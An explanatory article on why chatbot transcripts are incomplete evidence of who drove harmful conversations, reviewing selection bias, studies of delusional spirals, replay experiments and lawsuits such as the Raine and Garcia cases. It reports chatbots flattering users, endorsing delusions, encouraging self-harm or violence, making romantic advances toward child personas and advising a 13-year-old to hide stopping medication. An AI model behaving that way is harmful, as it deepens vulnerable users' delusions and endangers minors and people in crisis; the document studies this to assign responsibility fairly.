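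The data export that ChatGPT users can request contains their custom instructions. It also keeps discarded branches of conversations, as Moore and colleagues found when they used these files to study delusional chats. HCODX's *ChatGPT Exporter*, which turns the export into readable documents, includes only the active branch. A lawyer who works from such a copy will not find the rejected replies, even though the client's raw file contains them.

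According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export cannot restore chats the user has already deleted. OpenAI also says that temporary chats never enter the chat history. Memory is even harder to reconstruct because the current version keeps updating its summary of the user, and the summary on the day of the export may differ from the one the model received during an earlier chat.

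Even the account holder's screen can omit part of a conversation. In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, a ChatGPT user describes editing an early message on a phone and losing sight of more than 300 later ones, which still turned up in search results. A parent scrolling through that chat would have read the edited branch and probably taken it for the whole conversation.

A court exhibit contains what one side chose to file. US federal evidence rules let the other side have the court consider omitted passages when fairness requires it, but only if that side has them. The company usually holds the fullest record, while the family may have only what is on a phone. Confidentiality can also keep a record from the people most concerned, as when Garcia could not read her son's last messages.

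| Record | What it shows | What it usually hides |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The lines on one screen | Instructions, memory, discarded replies, the rest of the chat |
| Shared ChatGPT link | One path through a chat, or a single reply | Instructions, memory, discarded replies, other chats |
| ChatGPT data export | Surviving chats, custom instructions and, in the raw file, discarded branches | Deleted and temporary chats, and probably what memory held on a given day |
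| Court exhibit | Passages that a party chose to file | Passages that neither side filed or that the court sealed |

### An edited interview and a public link

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published an interview with LaMDA, the company's chatbot model, as evidence that it was sentient. Lemoine and a collaborator disclosed that they had joined several sessions into one text, and said they had edited some of their own prompts for readability but none of LaMDA's replies.

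Editing a transcript's prompts matters a great deal when the dispute is about what drew out the replies, even if the replies themselves are unchanged. LaMDA's most quoted reply, that it wants everyone to understand that it is a person, answers a prompt marked as edited. In that prompt, Lemoine assumes that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it is sentient and asks whether that is true. A model that continues text in a fitting way would probably agree. Readers of the published version could see that the question was leading, but not how Lemoine had first worded it or which passages he had left out when joining the sessions.

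The Gemini chat of November 2024 was much easier to check. Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot for coursework on ageing when it called him a burden on society and asked him to die. A public link let anyone read the conversation, a long run of homework questions with no role-play and no request for hostility. With only a screenshot, readers might have suspected that he had asked for the reply. Some still suspected a hidden voice message because the last prompt contained the word "Listen", which seems to have come with text he copied from a quiz page. Google accepted that the reply was real and described it as nonsensical and against its policies.

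Given the link, it is very unlikely that Reddy steered the model in that chat. But the link does not show how often Gemini would write such a reply to the same questions. Measuring that would take a replay test.

### Which chats the public sees

Most chats stay private, and the published ones are unusual. As an invented example, suppose that 1 chat in 1,000 escalates, and that people publish 1 in 100 of the escalated chats but only 1 in 100,000 of the others. Out of 10 million chats, 10,000 escalate and 100 of those are published, along with about 100 of the other 9,990,000. About half of the published chats therefore escalate, which is about 500 times the rate among all chats.

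The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning the number of escalated chats for each one that did not escalate:

odds among published chats = true odds × (publication rate of escalated chats ÷ publication rate of others)

Here the true odds are 1 to 999 and the publication rates differ by a factor of 1,000, so the odds among published chats are almost exactly 1 to 1. By the same rule, a wave of alarming transcripts is poor evidence that chatbots are getting worse. If press interest triples the chance that an escalated chat becomes public, the escalated share of published chats rises from 50% to 75% with no change in any chatbot. If the company also halves the rate of escalation, the share is still 60%, so the public record looks worse than it did at 50% even though the model is safer.

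A similar effect makes published chats misleading about who steered the conversation. For example, users might have asked for the dark turn in 800 of 1,000 escalated chats. A user who asked for a violent scene and got one has no reason to contact a newspaper, so perhaps 1 in 800 of those chats becomes public, compared with 1 in 50 of the other 200. That would give one published chat in which the user asked for the dark turn and four in which the model took it unasked. The model would have turned dark unasked in 80% of the published chats but only 20% of all the escalated ones.

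Shame probably also keeps some transcripts from being published. People who wrote much of the explicit material themselves have a strong reason to keep the chat private, but so do people whom a chatbot drew into something they regret.

An individual transcript can be accurate despite these omissions. The Gemini chat shows that the model could write such a reply to a student doing homework. But estimating how often chats escalate requires knowing how many did not, and companies hold that information.

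### Nineteen logs from people who reported harm

At FAccT 2026, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, Moore and colleagues presented the fullest study of harmful transcripts so far. They collected logs from 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, one of which ran to 5,067 messages. About 81% of the messages with a recorded model came from GPT-4o.

Between September 2025 and January 2026 the researchers ran a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They advertised it on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists referred some of the participants. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, that they could not process, such as images, or that showed no evidence of delusions.

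All 19 logs contain delusions because the researchers required this for inclusion, so the study cannot show how common such conversations are. Without a comparison group of harmless logs, it also cannot show which features set the harmful ones apart. Moore and colleagues say that their categories describe these logs and should not be used to diagnose others. The design does allow a close look at what people and chatbots wrote to each other once a delusion was present.

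#### How they labelled the messages

The researchers read through logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, covering flattery, attachment, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, taking into account the three messages before it. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about harm and a few others required a 9.

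To check the results, team members labelled 560 samples without seeing the model's answers. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the human judges and 0.566 between the model and the human majority.

The model's errors were mostly false positives. It found a match in 49 of the 280 random samples, while the human majority found a match in 25. Its accuracy varied a lot between codes. People confirmed 11 of the 12 messages it had marked as romantic interest from the chatbot, but only 4 of the 13 it had marked as giving the user or their ideas grand significance.

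#### What the logs contained

The chatbot flattered the user in some way in more than 70% of its messages, according to Moore and colleagues' summary of the published paper. (The preprint's introduction gave a figure above 80%, but its results agreed with the lower one.) Explicit praise or encouragement appeared in 65% of its messages and grand significance in 37.5%, though the checks suggest this last figure is much too high.

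Several codes exist in matching versions for the two sides of the conversation:

| Content of the message | Share of chatbot messages | Share of user messages |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusional belief | 29.4% | 15.5% |
| Mystical themes such as awakening | 41.7% | 19.3% |
| Claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Romantic interest in the other party | 9.1% | 5.8% |
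| Friendship or partnership with the other party | 10.8% | 21.6% |

These are averages in which each participant counts equally. That matters because three people supplied 57% of all the messages.

The chatbot endorsed delusional beliefs about twice as often as the users did, but this does not establish that it was leading them. Chatbots usually write longer messages, so each one has more room for a delusional sentence, and the table does not show who raised an idea first. The researchers' summaries of individual logs suggest that the chatbot led in some cases and the user in others. One user offered articles and the accounts of people they knew as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger. Another asked the chatbot to disregard reality, and a third grew attached to a character while writing a screenplay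 and then had the chatbot play that character.

#### Romantic replies

Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages as in any three messages. They estimate the chance for any three messages as 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the overall rate.

The 7.4 must be an odds ratio, as a caption in the paper indicates. With p at 9.1%, the chance of a romantic reply in any three messages is about 25%, and 7.4 times that would exceed 100%. As an odds ratio, 7.4 means the chance rose from about 25% to about 70%, so the chatbot was nearly three times as likely to answer romantically.

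That is still a large difference, but it does not show that the user's message caused the reply. Suppose that one chat in ten is a love story in which 80% of each side's messages are romantic, whatever the other has just written, and that the other nine contain no romance. The researchers' formula gives a 22% chance that any three messages include a romantic one. But users send romantic messages only in the love stories, where at least one of the chatbot's next two replies is romantic 96% of the time. The gap appears even though neither side influences the other. In the real logs both sides probably responded to each other, and the statistic would look much the same whoever had started.

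The same doubt applies to the finding that conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may keep people talking, or people who would have talked for hours anyway may be more likely to become romantic.

#### Suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent and kept 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed the user to help in 56.4%. It encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

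The preprint gives the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged or assisted violence as 17% in one sentence and 33.3% in a figure. The summary of the published version also gives 33.3%, and gives 16.7% for cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence, so the preprint's 17% is probably the second percentage, reported by mistake.

The higher figure is the right one to quote, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers checked the users' violent messages by hand but relied on the model to judge the chatbot's replies, and in the validation sample people confirmed only 3 of the model's 10 matches for encouraging violence. Only two participants had five or more violent messages, so the percentage may mostly reflect their conversations.

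#### What the researchers had to leave out

Even these logs are incomplete. Five participants supplied only one conversation each. For those who sent ChatGPT's raw export, the researchers kept only one branch of each conversation, so readers cannot tell from the study's counts how often people regenerated replies. The researchers also dropped hidden messages such as system instructions, which they note can influence the visible reply.

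Ten of the 19 logs came in the raw format, though, so someone with access could still count the discarded replies. Comparing them with the replies users kept would show whether these users were choosing the more delusional answers.

Chat logs don't show the user's life outside the chat. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who reported such spirals. Many had begun with practical tasks and drifted towards emotional support or role-play, and some described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Someone reading only the log could easily attribute effects to the chatbot's words that came partly from lack of sleep.

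### Transcripts made by testers

Testers avoid part of the selection problem because they choose characters before anyone knows how the chats will turn out. ParentsTogether Action worked with Heat Initiative, another child-safety group, on *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, in which adult researchers posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15 on Character.AI. For each child, they picked ten characters that might appeal to someone that age and had at least 5,000 earlier interactions. They chatted with each character for 15 minutes, stating the child's age within the first five, and had longer chats of 30 to 60 minutes with 26 of the 50.

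In about 50 hours the testers counted 669 harmful replies, or roughly one every five minutes. They classified 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm to the child or others, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech.

The rate depends on how the testers worked. They dropped characters that gave perfunctory replies and kept those that could suggest their own topics, which gave the characters more chances to do harm. They also defined grooming broadly, including excessive praise and cuddling. Because they counted replies rather than chats, many of the 669 could have come from a few long conversations.

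ParentsTogether Action states that the testers raised sensitive topics in some conversations and the characters did so in others, but its totals combine the two. The published examples make it easier to see who raised a topic. In one, the tester playing a 15-year-old boy mentioned that his father wanted to shoot up the factory that had fired him, and a character based on the footballer Patrick Mahomes gave the dreadful answer that this was understandable. In another, the tester told a *Star Wars* character that she was 13 and took medication for depression. The character was the first to suggest that she stop taking it, and advised her on hiding this from her parents.

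An art teacher character went further without prompting. It offered the 12-year-old persona a private lesson, swore her to secrecy and confessed to romantic thoughts about someone at the school. The tester guessed that it meant her and said she felt the same, so both sides drove the story from then on. This is stronger evidence than the Mahomes chat that the chatbot steered the conversation, although the character's creator may have written a hint of romance into its definition, which the published examples do not include.

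ParentsTogether Action put its full transcripts online, so readers can check who raised each subject. Its description of its method does not mention regenerated replies, so readers have to assume that the testers kept the first reply each time.

The testers also recorded things that a chat log would probably miss. When they stopped writing, Character.AI sent emails and notifications in the characters' names urging them to come back. One character asked a tester her age, and the service blocked her when she tried to type "13", though she had given the same age earlier in the chat. Someone reading only the log might think the girl had avoided the question.

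How testers reach a model also affects what their transcripts can show. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the chat apps that people use with the interfaces that companies offer to developers, in 56 conversations of 20 turns, and reported that researchers almost never test the apps. A model reached through a developer interface usually runs without the app's hidden instructions and memory, so it may behave better or worse than it does for the public.

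### Which way the omissions point

Most omissions can make the model look either more or less to blame, depending on what is missing.

| What is missing | The model looks more to blame if | The model looks less to blame if |
|---|---|---|
| Saved instructions and memory | The user had asked for agreement | The user had asked for honest criticism, or the company's own prompt encouraged agreement |
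| Discarded replies | The user kept the most extreme ones | The user threw the extreme ones away |
| Edits to the chatbot's replies | The user made them more explicit | The user toned them down |
| The rest of the conversation | The excerpt starts after the user's request | The company quotes only the messages that urged the user to seek help |
| Other chats | Harmless chats stay private | Someone deleted the harmful chats, or nobody found them |
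| Messages outside the chat | The user was following a script from an online forum | The service kept sending notifications to bring the user back |

The Stanford figures illustrate the fourth row. From the same logs, a company could truthfully say that its chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in more than half of the suicidal exchanges, and a family's lawyer could truthfully say that it encouraged self-harm in a tenth of them.

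The problem in the fifth row distorts public debate the most, mainly by making escalation look common. It makes escalation look rarer when people leave no record or their families never find the chats, as could have happened with Sophie Rottenberg's parents.

For a single ChatGPT conversation, the raw export can fill in much of the first two rows and part of the fifth. A family that still has access to the account would be wise to request the export before deleting anything, and to keep the original file as well as the readable copy.

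## Experiments that separate the user's influence from the model's

In a replay test, a tester reruns a conversation with one thing changed and counts how often it still escalates. This can help show what would have happened without the user's persona or with another company's model, which even a raw export with every branch intact can't show. To separate the user's influence from the model's, the tester compares how far the rate of escalation falls when only the user's settings change, when only the selection of replies changes, and when only the model changes.

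### Replaying a single turn

Suppose the man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him is talking to a chatbot, and at turn 40 it agrees that they are watching the house. A tester restores everything the model had read before that reply and has the same model write 200 new ones (these figures are invented).

If 120 of the 200 agree with him, the recorded reply was typical of that model in that context. If only two agree, it was unusual. The man may have received it by chance, he may have regenerated or edited the reply, or the tester may be missing something the model had read. If the model agrees 1% of the time, someone who draws five replies has a 5% chance of seeing at least one that agrees. If none of the 200 agree, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, but not necessarily zero.

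Even if a reply is typical of the model in a given context, the user may have influenced it, because he wrote part of that context. To test the effect of his custom instructions, the tester deletes them and samples new replies. Giving the same context to a different model tests the effect of the model. To test the effect of the user's choices among regenerated replies, the tester finds the model's first reply in the discarded branches and continues from there to see whether the conversation goes the same way.

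*Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a paper about training models to report what influenced their answers, treats this kind of rerun as the reference standard for influence, but notes that the method depends on testers being able to remove an item without changing the task. This is easy for a stray suggestion in a question and hard for a system prompt or a conversation history.

If the man's persona instructions made the chatbot conspiratorial from the first turn, deleting them at turn 40 leaves 39 turns of replies that they shaped, and the model will probably continue in the same vein. The replay then understates the persona's effect. To measure the whole effect, researchers would have to delete the persona at the start and run all 40 turns again, with someone standing in for the man.

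### When the causes combine

Suppose a tester does run whole conversations, 20 times under each of four conditions. The tester gives the chatbot either neutral settings or the user's persona, and either keeps every first reply or regenerates and picks as the user did. These results are invented:

| Conversations that escalate | First replies kept | Replies regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral settings | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
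| User's persona | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Two escalations happen with neither the persona nor regeneration. The persona alone adds 4, and regeneration alone adds 3. If these effects simply added up, there would be 9 escalations when both are present, but there are 15. The extra 6 happen only when the two are combined, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

How the combined effect of 13 is divided between the persona and regeneration depends on which is counted first. If the persona is counted first, it gets 4 and regeneration gets 9. If regeneration is counted first, it gets 3 and the persona gets 10. Averaging the two results is a convention, and the data don't support it over any other split.

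The same numbers are also fully explained if the two effects multiply. The persona triples the baseline rate of 2 and regeneration multiplies it by 2.5, which gives exactly 15. Whether the combined rate looks surprising therefore depends on whether the effects are expected to add or multiply. For counting how many people are harmed, the additive comparison is usually more relevant.

With 20 runs per condition, chance could also explain the extra 6. Its standard error is about 3.7, so an excess this large could easily occur even if the true effects simply add. With 100 runs per condition and the same proportions, the excess would be 30 with a standard error of about 8, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

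The table covers only one model. Adding a second would double the number of conditions to eight, and also varying saved memory would bring it to sixteen.

### Other chatbots in Allan Brooks's conversation

Nobody has published a replay of a real case that varies all of these factors. Several teams have varied the model.

In 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. The conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words, according to Fortune (2025). Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who reported the story in The New York Times that August, also had Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini continue the conversation from different points. Both replied much as ChatGPT had, whichever point they started from.

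Claude and Gemini were responding to ChatGPT's earlier replies as well as Brooks's messages. ChatGPT had already spent weeks confirming the discovery, and a model tends to continue in the role it has been given. The test shows that such a history leads other models to go along with the discovery too. It doesn't establish that ChatGPT was no different from other chatbots, because it can't show whether Claude or Gemini would have produced that history from Brooks's opening question.

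Brooks's case gives some reason to doubt that they would. He eventually broke free with help from Gemini, which he consulted outside the long conversation. The contrast suggests that the accumulated text was the main cause of the agreement, but only tentatively, because he and the reporters may have used different versions of Gemini.

### Real logs replayed in many models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this on a much larger scale, with logs from 18 of the 19 people in the earlier Stanford study. The researchers cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and kept 589 that clearly showed one or more of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. For each user message in a window, the tested model read the real conversation up to that point and wrote one reply, which the researchers scored. The next test used the original chatbot's reply instead, so the tested model's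 replies never influenced the rest of the conversation.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did the scoring. On an earlier set of human-labelled messages, it matched the human majority about 80% of the time (kappa 0.51, moderate agreement).

| Reply written by | Endorses a delusion | Shows romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot (mostly GPT-4o) | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
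| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

Within each column, every model read the same messages from the same users. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in about one reply in 80, and Grok 4.20 did so in five out of eight. A user's messages can't fully explain a delusional reply if another model almost never writes one in response to the same messages.

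GPT-5.4 came out in 2026, after a year of lawsuits and news stories about this problem, so comparing it with a chatbot that someone used in 2025 may be unfair. GPT-4 Turbo is a better comparison. It predates GPT-4o and endorsed delusions half as often, although it was worse at discouraging self-harm. The windows are slightly biased against GPT-4o, because the researchers chose them for the bad behaviour of a chatbot that was usually GPT-4o. This bias doesn't affect the comparison between Grok and GPT-5.4.

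#### The gap between GPT-4o and itself

The top two rows of the table need more careful interpretation. Averaged over the four delusion-related behaviours, the original replies scored 86.2% and GPT-4o's fresh ones scored 50.3%. A company could attribute the gap to users, arguing that they had regenerated replies until the chatbot agreed with them.

Moore and colleagues expected a large gap because they had picked the windows for their harmful content. If a chatbot gives a delusional reply exactly half the time and its users never regenerate replies, about 5% of its ten-reply windows will contain eight or more delusional replies by chance. In those windows, an average of 82% of replies will be delusional, but rerunning them will give an average of 50%.

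The researchers did select windows this way, starting from the tenth in which a behaviour was most frequent, with a lower cutoff for rare behaviours, and checking by hand that the behaviour was present. Differences in the replay may also have widened the gap, since it left out the app's hidden instructions and the users' saved memory and used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Some users probably regenerated replies, which may have widened the gap further. Replaying randomly chosen windows would remove the effect of the researchers' selection.

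#### Longer histories

The team also added more of the original conversation before each window. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies, up from 30.0%. Each additional 100 messages raised the share of its replies that were delusional by about 4 percentage points and the share that were romantic or friendly by about 6, even after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the added text. Its rate of flattery didn't change measurably.

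The added messages came from both sides, so this is an effect of the shared history and not of the user alone. One exchange, in which a user wanted to travel the world telling the story of the chatbot's birth, suggests how this can work. In its written reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 treated the conversation as an established piece of creative writing, in which it could keep playing a character that was alive through the user's love. Nothing in the user's message suggests that they saw it as fiction.

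### The same history in five models

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, found that the effect of conversation history varies between models, even in direction, so a tester cannot measure it on one model and assume the result holds for others.

One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant on the ordinary ChatGPT site. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself Anima and claiming to be conscious. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a test message, such as one describing a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for both risky and protective behaviour.

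GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also got significantly worse. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had average risk scores of 0.26 and 0.12, and both became more protective as the history grew. They often used the established relationship to redirect Lee, and took responsibility for earlier replies that they hadn't written.

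The same 116 turns made one chatbot more dangerous and another more careful, so how much Lee's messages contributed depends on which model receives them.

When a user with no history declared love to Grok 4.1 Fast, it replied that it had no feelings. When the researchers tried a version of the message that called it Anima and mentioned shared discoveries, it declared love in return. The added text acted as a very short persona, though the researchers ran this test only as an exploratory check.

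Nicholls and colleagues collected a single reply for most combinations of model, history and message. For two combinations, they generated five more replies. Claude took the same position each time, while Grok endorsed a veiled suicidal message in four replies and hedged in the fifth. The first reply was fairly representative in these two cases, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone working from a log with one reply per turn.

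### The app as a separate cause

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a Princeton audit, measured how much the chat app changes a model's replies. The language model Kimi K2 played the user in 14 scenarios, including suspicions about vaccines and the beginnings of mania. Each scenario ran for 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the developer interface and once on the ChatGPT site, where research assistants pasted the messages in by hand. They used temporary chats so that no conversation could influence the next.

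Two assistants scored each reply for harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, bad advice and reinforcing delusions) and protective behaviour (pushing back, calming, redirecting and suggesting help). One reply could receive several marks, each worth one to three points.

| Average points per reply | GPT-4o, developer interface | GPT-4o, ChatGPT site | GPT-5, developer interface | GPT-5, ChatGPT site |
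|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Protective behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

This is a full two-by-two design, and its effects aren't additive either. Starting from GPT-5 on the developer interface, moving to the site adds 0.31 harmful points and changing the model to GPT-4o adds 10.75. Together, these changes should put GPT-4o on the site at about 13, but it scored 7.40. Something about the site lowered GPT-4o's score and slightly raised GPT-5's.

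The two assistants' scores for individual behaviours correlated only moderately, at 0.41, but the pattern held whichever grader the researchers used. The pattern complicates replays of ChatGPT logs, because researchers can't correct for the missing app without knowing whether it makes the model behave better or worse. Moore and colleagues suspected that leaving out the app had made their replay too mild, whereas GPT-4o in the Princeton audit behaved far worse without it.

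The date of a test also matters. The researchers compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 on the developer interface with results that another tester had published in August for the same 14 openings. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour about ten to one. By October the ratio had flipped, although the model's name was the same. Replaying an August conversation in October would therefore have tested a chatbot that behaved differently from the one the user had talked to.

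### The user can't be rerun

All of these experiments can replace the chatbot, but none can repeat the conversation with the same person, as if for the first time, to see what they would have said to a kinder or blunter reply.

Replays with fixed user messages ignore how the user would have responded to a different reply. If a different model tells a delusional man that nobody is watching him and asks whether he has slept, his recorded next message, "I knew it, which one of them?", no longer makes sense. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in customer service, where a recorded "yes" becomes incoherent once the new chatbot has asked a different question. This can be unfair to a careful model, because the test leaves out any good its first careful reply might have done. It can also hide harm that builds up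 when a person responds to a model's own suggestions.

The alternative is to let a simulated user react to the chatbot. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) keeps the scenario and the simulator fixed but lets the simulated user's messages adapt to each chatbot. The simulator is Claude Sonnet 5, chosen from six candidate models based on five experts' ratings of how realistic they were. This design keeps conversations coherent, but the chatbots no longer answer the same messages, so the final difference between two chatbots includes the effect each had on what the user wrote. That difference is useful for judging a chatbot's total effect, but it can't separate the influence of the chatbot's words from that of the user's.

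The instructions given to a simulated user also set in advance how much the user steers the conversation. The Princeton team told Kimi K2 to be very trusting and to let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to be the main instigator and never to end the conversation. Harm in that experiment therefore shows how the chatbots respond to a user who follows willingly. If the team had told Kimi K2 to instigate, the conversations would presumably have escalated more, and the simulated user would have caused more of the escalation.

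Simulated users sometimes behave unlike people in crisis. In one of the Princeton conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept messaging from an ambulance and later from the hospital, and GPT-5 responded positively throughout. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too alike in style and never realistically frustrated. Those were practical tasks, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but a person losing sleep over a conspiracy is surely harder to imitate than a customer.

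#### Estimating the chatbot's effect on the person

The cleanest experiment would assign people prone to delusions to chatbots that behave differently. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) ruled this out as unethical and looked for signs of influence in the Stanford logs instead. They tested whether delusional messages from the user or the chatbot helped predict later ones from the other, beyond what the other's own earlier messages predicted.

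A model in which influence runs both ways fitted significantly better than one in which the chatbot has no effect on the person. With about 390,000 messages, even a small influence would give a significant result, so the estimated sizes are more informative. A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, 5.68 on the log-odds scale, which halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started much smaller, at 1.25, but faded more slowly and was the larger effect after about two turns. On average, the most important influence was the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages, which roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional.

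Those results fit what the replays show about inherited history. A user introduces an idea, the chatbot repeats it, and the chatbot's own text in the context then keeps it going. Mehta and colleagues don't present this as proof of cause, and a sleepless week or a saved persona that the researchers couldn't see might produce similar results.

Occasionally the model changes while a real person is using a chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who returned to ChatGPT after hospital treatment for psychosis and found it had been upgraded to GPT-5, which she called "much harder to manipulate". She relapsed a few months later, after losing sleep while travelling. Her medication had also changed, so this single case can't measure the new model's effect, but it is a reminder that a better chatbot can reduce one cause and leave others in place.

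### Records for a fair test

Most of the information needed to replay a conversation is missing from the logs that outsiders have. In the Stanford collection, Moore and colleagues couldn't identify the chatbot's model for nine of the 19 people. Even knowing the model's name isn't enough, because one name can cover several versions. Nicholls and colleagues tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the *DelusionEval* team tested the November 2024 version, so neither tested the more flattering versions of 2025. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, so outsiders can no longer rerun those versions, although the company may still be able to.

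For a single disputed conversation, a tester would need:

- the exact version of the model behind each reply, with its settings for randomness, and a note of any reply that the service passed to a different model, as ChatGPT has done with some sensitive messages;
- the full context behind each reply, as it stood after the service had dropped or condensed older messages;
- every discarded reply and branch, in order and with times;
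- the original wording of any reply the user edited, and when they edited it;
- whatever the company's filters blocked or cut short.

A service that stored the exact input and output of every model call would already have nearly all of this. Only the company can supply what a user's raw export leaves out.

Before the first run, the tester should also decide what counts as escalation, how many replays to do, and how to pick among regenerated replies. Scorers should not know which condition each transcript came from. Without these rules, either side could rerun the test until they got the result they wanted.

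A tester who has only the export can compare the replies the user kept with the rejected ones. They can also run the visible conversation, with and without the custom instructions, through whichever version of the model is still available. If the recorded replies are common under both conditions, the instructions probably weren't needed at that point in the conversation. If they are rare, the tester can't tell whether the user selected them or the model had input that the export leaves out.

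## How companies, families and courts argue over user-shaped replies

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that their complaint alleged ChatGPT had built a relationship with him and drawn him away from the people who could have helped. In November, OpenAI told the court that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

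A replay test could check part of that claim, but lawyers mostly fit chat logs into older legal categories, arguing over who provided the content, whether the product was defective, whether the user misused or altered it, and how to divide the blame.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI first objected to how the Raines had quoted the chats, saying in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint contained "selective portions" that needed more context. In its court filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. OpenAI also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people ignored him when he asked them for help.

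The referrals are good evidence that the safeguards worked some of the time. But the Raines say the same chatbot also discussed methods with Adam and offered to help with a suicide note, and the referrals don't rule that out. Without a count of the bad replies, the number of good ones shows little about how well the safeguards worked overall. The number also helps the parents, because each referral suggests that OpenAI's software detected a sign of danger and then let the chat continue.

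OpenAI's second argument was that Adam had misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms, which forbid using it for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this argument disturbing and said that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else". The terms help OpenAI show that it did not intend such use, but they also show that it had considered that people might do it.

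### What each side can fairly claim

The user's controls give each side something to work with.

| What the user did | The company's best point | The family's best point |
|---|---|---|
| Chose or wrote a character | A user, often a stranger, wrote the premise | The company's model wrote the replies |
| Saved custom instructions | The user asked for this behaviour in advance | The company decides which instructions its model will follow |
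| Regenerated a reply | The user rejected milder replies | The model produced the reply that the user kept |
| Edited a reply | The model never wrote those words | The model wrote the next reply, and the company chose to allow editing |

The company's case is strongest when an adult knowingly writes dark fiction. Many people want a frightening villain, and a company can't easily tell from the text whether the user is enjoying a story or in serious distress. If companies were held responsible for everything users could produce with these controls, they would probably remove them. That would also hurt users like those in Fan and colleagues' study who rewrote a companion's replies to stop it insulting them.

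Families answer that the company built the controls, decided who could use them and made money from the result. Garcia's complaint quotes Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, telling The Washington Post in 2022 that he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form". Garcia (2025) told the Senate subcommittee that chatbot memory captures a psychiatric profile of children. On this view, a teenager's messages are partly a response to software that has learned what keeps him talking.

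Warnings are part of the same dispute. Barron notes that Character.AI had one in small type, reminding users that everything characters say is made up. A 14-year-old probably already knew that Daenerys was fictional, but the reminder didn't warn him or his parents that he might come to depend on her.

### Whose content is it?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US federal law, shields online companies from liability for what other people post on their platforms. The shield covers information from "another information content provider", which the law defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If somebody posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the poster but generally can't sue Facebook.

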